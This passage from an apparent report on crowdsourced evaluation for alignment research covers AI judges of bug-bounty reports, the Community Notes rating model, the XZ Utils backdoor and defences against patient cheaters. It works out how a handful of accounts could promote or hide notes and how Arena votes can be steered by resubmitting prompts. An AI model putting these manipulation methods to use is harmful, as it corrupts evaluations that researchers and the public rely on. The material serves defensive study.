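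*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could screen reports, using 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, a large bug-bounty website. Reviewers had rejected 1,400 of them, or 14%. The true share of invalid reports on HackerOne is probably much higher, because the data include only reports that somebody chose to make public.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected |
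|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% |
| RoBERTa, trained on such reports | 88% | 96% | 43% |

Accepting every report would have scored 86%, so GPT-5's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If a project received 1,000 reports, 800 of them invalid, GPT-5 would at these rates accept 182 valid reports and 580 invalid ones, raising the valid share only from 20% to 24%. Newer models may well do better. Zheng and colleagues also found that giving the models a list of common reasons for rejection helped, at least for one type of flaw. A red-teaming project should test a model judge on submissions that experts have rejected, since its overall accuracy may be a very poor measure of how well it stops bad ones.

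### Community Notes

Most voters on Arena presumably have no stake in the result, but Community Notes relies on volunteers who often have strong political loyalties. They write short corrections to posts on X (formerly Twitter) and rate one another's notes. Under simple majority voting, the side with more active members would decide which notes appeared.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who developed the system at Twitter, describe its basic rating model in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title. Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The model predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$:

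$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings and $i_u$ measures how generously the person rates. The person's viewpoint is $f_u$, and $f_n$ measures how strongly the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the support that viewpoint and generosity can't explain. The software estimates all of these from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It penalises large values of $i_n$ more heavily than large values of $f_n$, so the model attributes a note's support to a shared viewpoint when that could explain it. In this version, a note appears publicly if $i_n$ reaches 0.40.

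As a small example, suppose there are no penalties or differences in generosity, $\mu$ is 0.3, and the raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The average rating is then $0.3+i_n+f_n$ in the first camp and $0.3+i_n-f_n$ in the second. The $f_n$ terms cancel when we add these, so $i_n$ is the average of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3, regardless of the camps' sizes.

| | First camp: "helpful" | Second camp: "helpful" | All raters | $i_n$ | Shown? |
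|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.20 | No |
| Note 2 | 48 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 78% | 0.48 | Yes |

The note with less support overall appears because both camps mostly like it. Another thousand supporters from the first camp wouldn't help Note 1.

An attacker therefore needs accounts that seem to belong to the other side. If seven accounts with a history of voting like the second camp rated Note 1 helpful, its score would rise to 0.41 and the note would appear. Blocking a note can also take few accounts. If twelve such accounts rated Note 2 unhelpful, its score would fall to 0.39 and the note would disappear, even though 70% of all raters still found it helpful.

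The notes that appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 public notes on that subject and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But a demanding rule also hides many good notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X had not shown the note to all users in 209 cases (74%). The group chose the posts and judged accuracy itself, so the percentage may not apply to other subjects.

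Requiring agreement also causes delays. Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel (2024) found that adding a note cut later reposts by almost half, but concluded that notes may arrive too late to greatly reduce the spread of misleading posts. A false post may do most of its damage in a day. Delay would matter less for most research data, because a project can wait a month for a verdict on a chatbot reply.

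The evidence on manipulation comes mainly from simulations. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that bad raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted when they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. Real attackers would have to build up enough suitable accounts without X noticing, and the simulations can't show how often anyone manages this.

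An alignment project could use such a rule for questions where opposing sides both need to trust the answer, such as whether a chatbot's reply is politically biased. It would work poorly for finding harms that only one group notices, because it would discard that group's objections as a matter of viewpoint.

### Contributors who behave well until it matters

The hardest contributor to stop is one who does good work for months and cheats only when the result is important. This has happened in volunteer software projects. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund disclosed that XZ Utils, a file-compression program included in many Linux systems, contained hidden code that could let intruders into computers. The contributor responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had done useful work for about two years and become one of the program's maintainers. Freund found the code only after noticing that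 logins had become slightly slow.

Checking volunteers against gold items would probably not catch a careful cheat. Suppose a volunteer judges 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 are gold items. She lies about the 20 replies from one company's model and judges all the others correctly. If two of those 20 are gold items, she scores 98% and looks like one of the best volunteers. Organisers could catch her by using many more gold items from that company's model and checking whether her errors all favour the same side. But they would have to guess in advance which company she would target, and she must not be able to recognise the gold items. If she lies only once, they have almost no chance of catching her this way.

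Reputation can make the damage worse. If a project weights votes by skill, months of honest work would give a dishonest volunteer more power when she finally lies. The organisers of DEF CON 2024 called for a reputation system, which could help reviewers decide whose reports to read first, but they should still check everyone's. Zheng and colleagues found that bug hunters with better reputations received more favourable verdicts in borderline cases, even when the reports were nearly identical. The comparison may have missed stronger evidence from the better-known hunters, but a patient cheat would benefit from any real favouritism. Limiting each person's influence would reduce the damage.

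Identity checks work well against one person with many accounts, but they don't stop people from cheating under their own names, and an organisation with enough money could recruit many people to do so. The checks also require volunteers to trust the project with personal information, which may be too much to ask of somebody reporting hate speech against their own community.

Random assignment is a much stronger defense, because patience doesn't help an attacker choose what to judge. If volunteers can pick their own items, three people working together can decide any item settled by a majority of five. If the project instead assigns five people at random from a large crowd, conspirators who make up 2% of the crowd have a majority on about 0.008% of items, and those who make up 10% have one on about 0.9%. Honest mistakes by the other raters would raise these figures somewhat.

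Arena assigns models at random, but its experience suggests that this defence is limited, because an attacker can keep submitting prompts and vote only when the target model appears. In the simulation, moving a model from second place to first took about 65 prompts per vote, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. A volunteer project could limit how many items people skip, but volunteers who read distressing material need to be able to skip it. As a compromise, the project could let volunteers rule out whole topics before they see any items, and look closely at anyone who skips most items but always votes on one company's model.

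Hiding the reviewers' identities makes it harder to bribe or threaten them, or to arrange for a friend to approve a report. It doesn't help if the patient cheat is a reviewer. Projects therefore also need to assign reviewers at random and have a second person check a sample of every reviewer's decisions, including those of the most trusted. They should also record who judged what, so that they can remove the votes of anyone found to be dishonest and recalculate the results.

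These conclusions rest mostly on arithmetic and simulations. There seems to be no published experiment in which patient cheats joined a volunteer project for alignment research and organisers tried to find them. Records from real projects can't replace such an experiment, because they include only the cheats who were caught. A project could run the experiment itself by asking a few trusted volunteers to work honestly for several months and then try to change a chosen result in a copy of the data that nobody will use for research.
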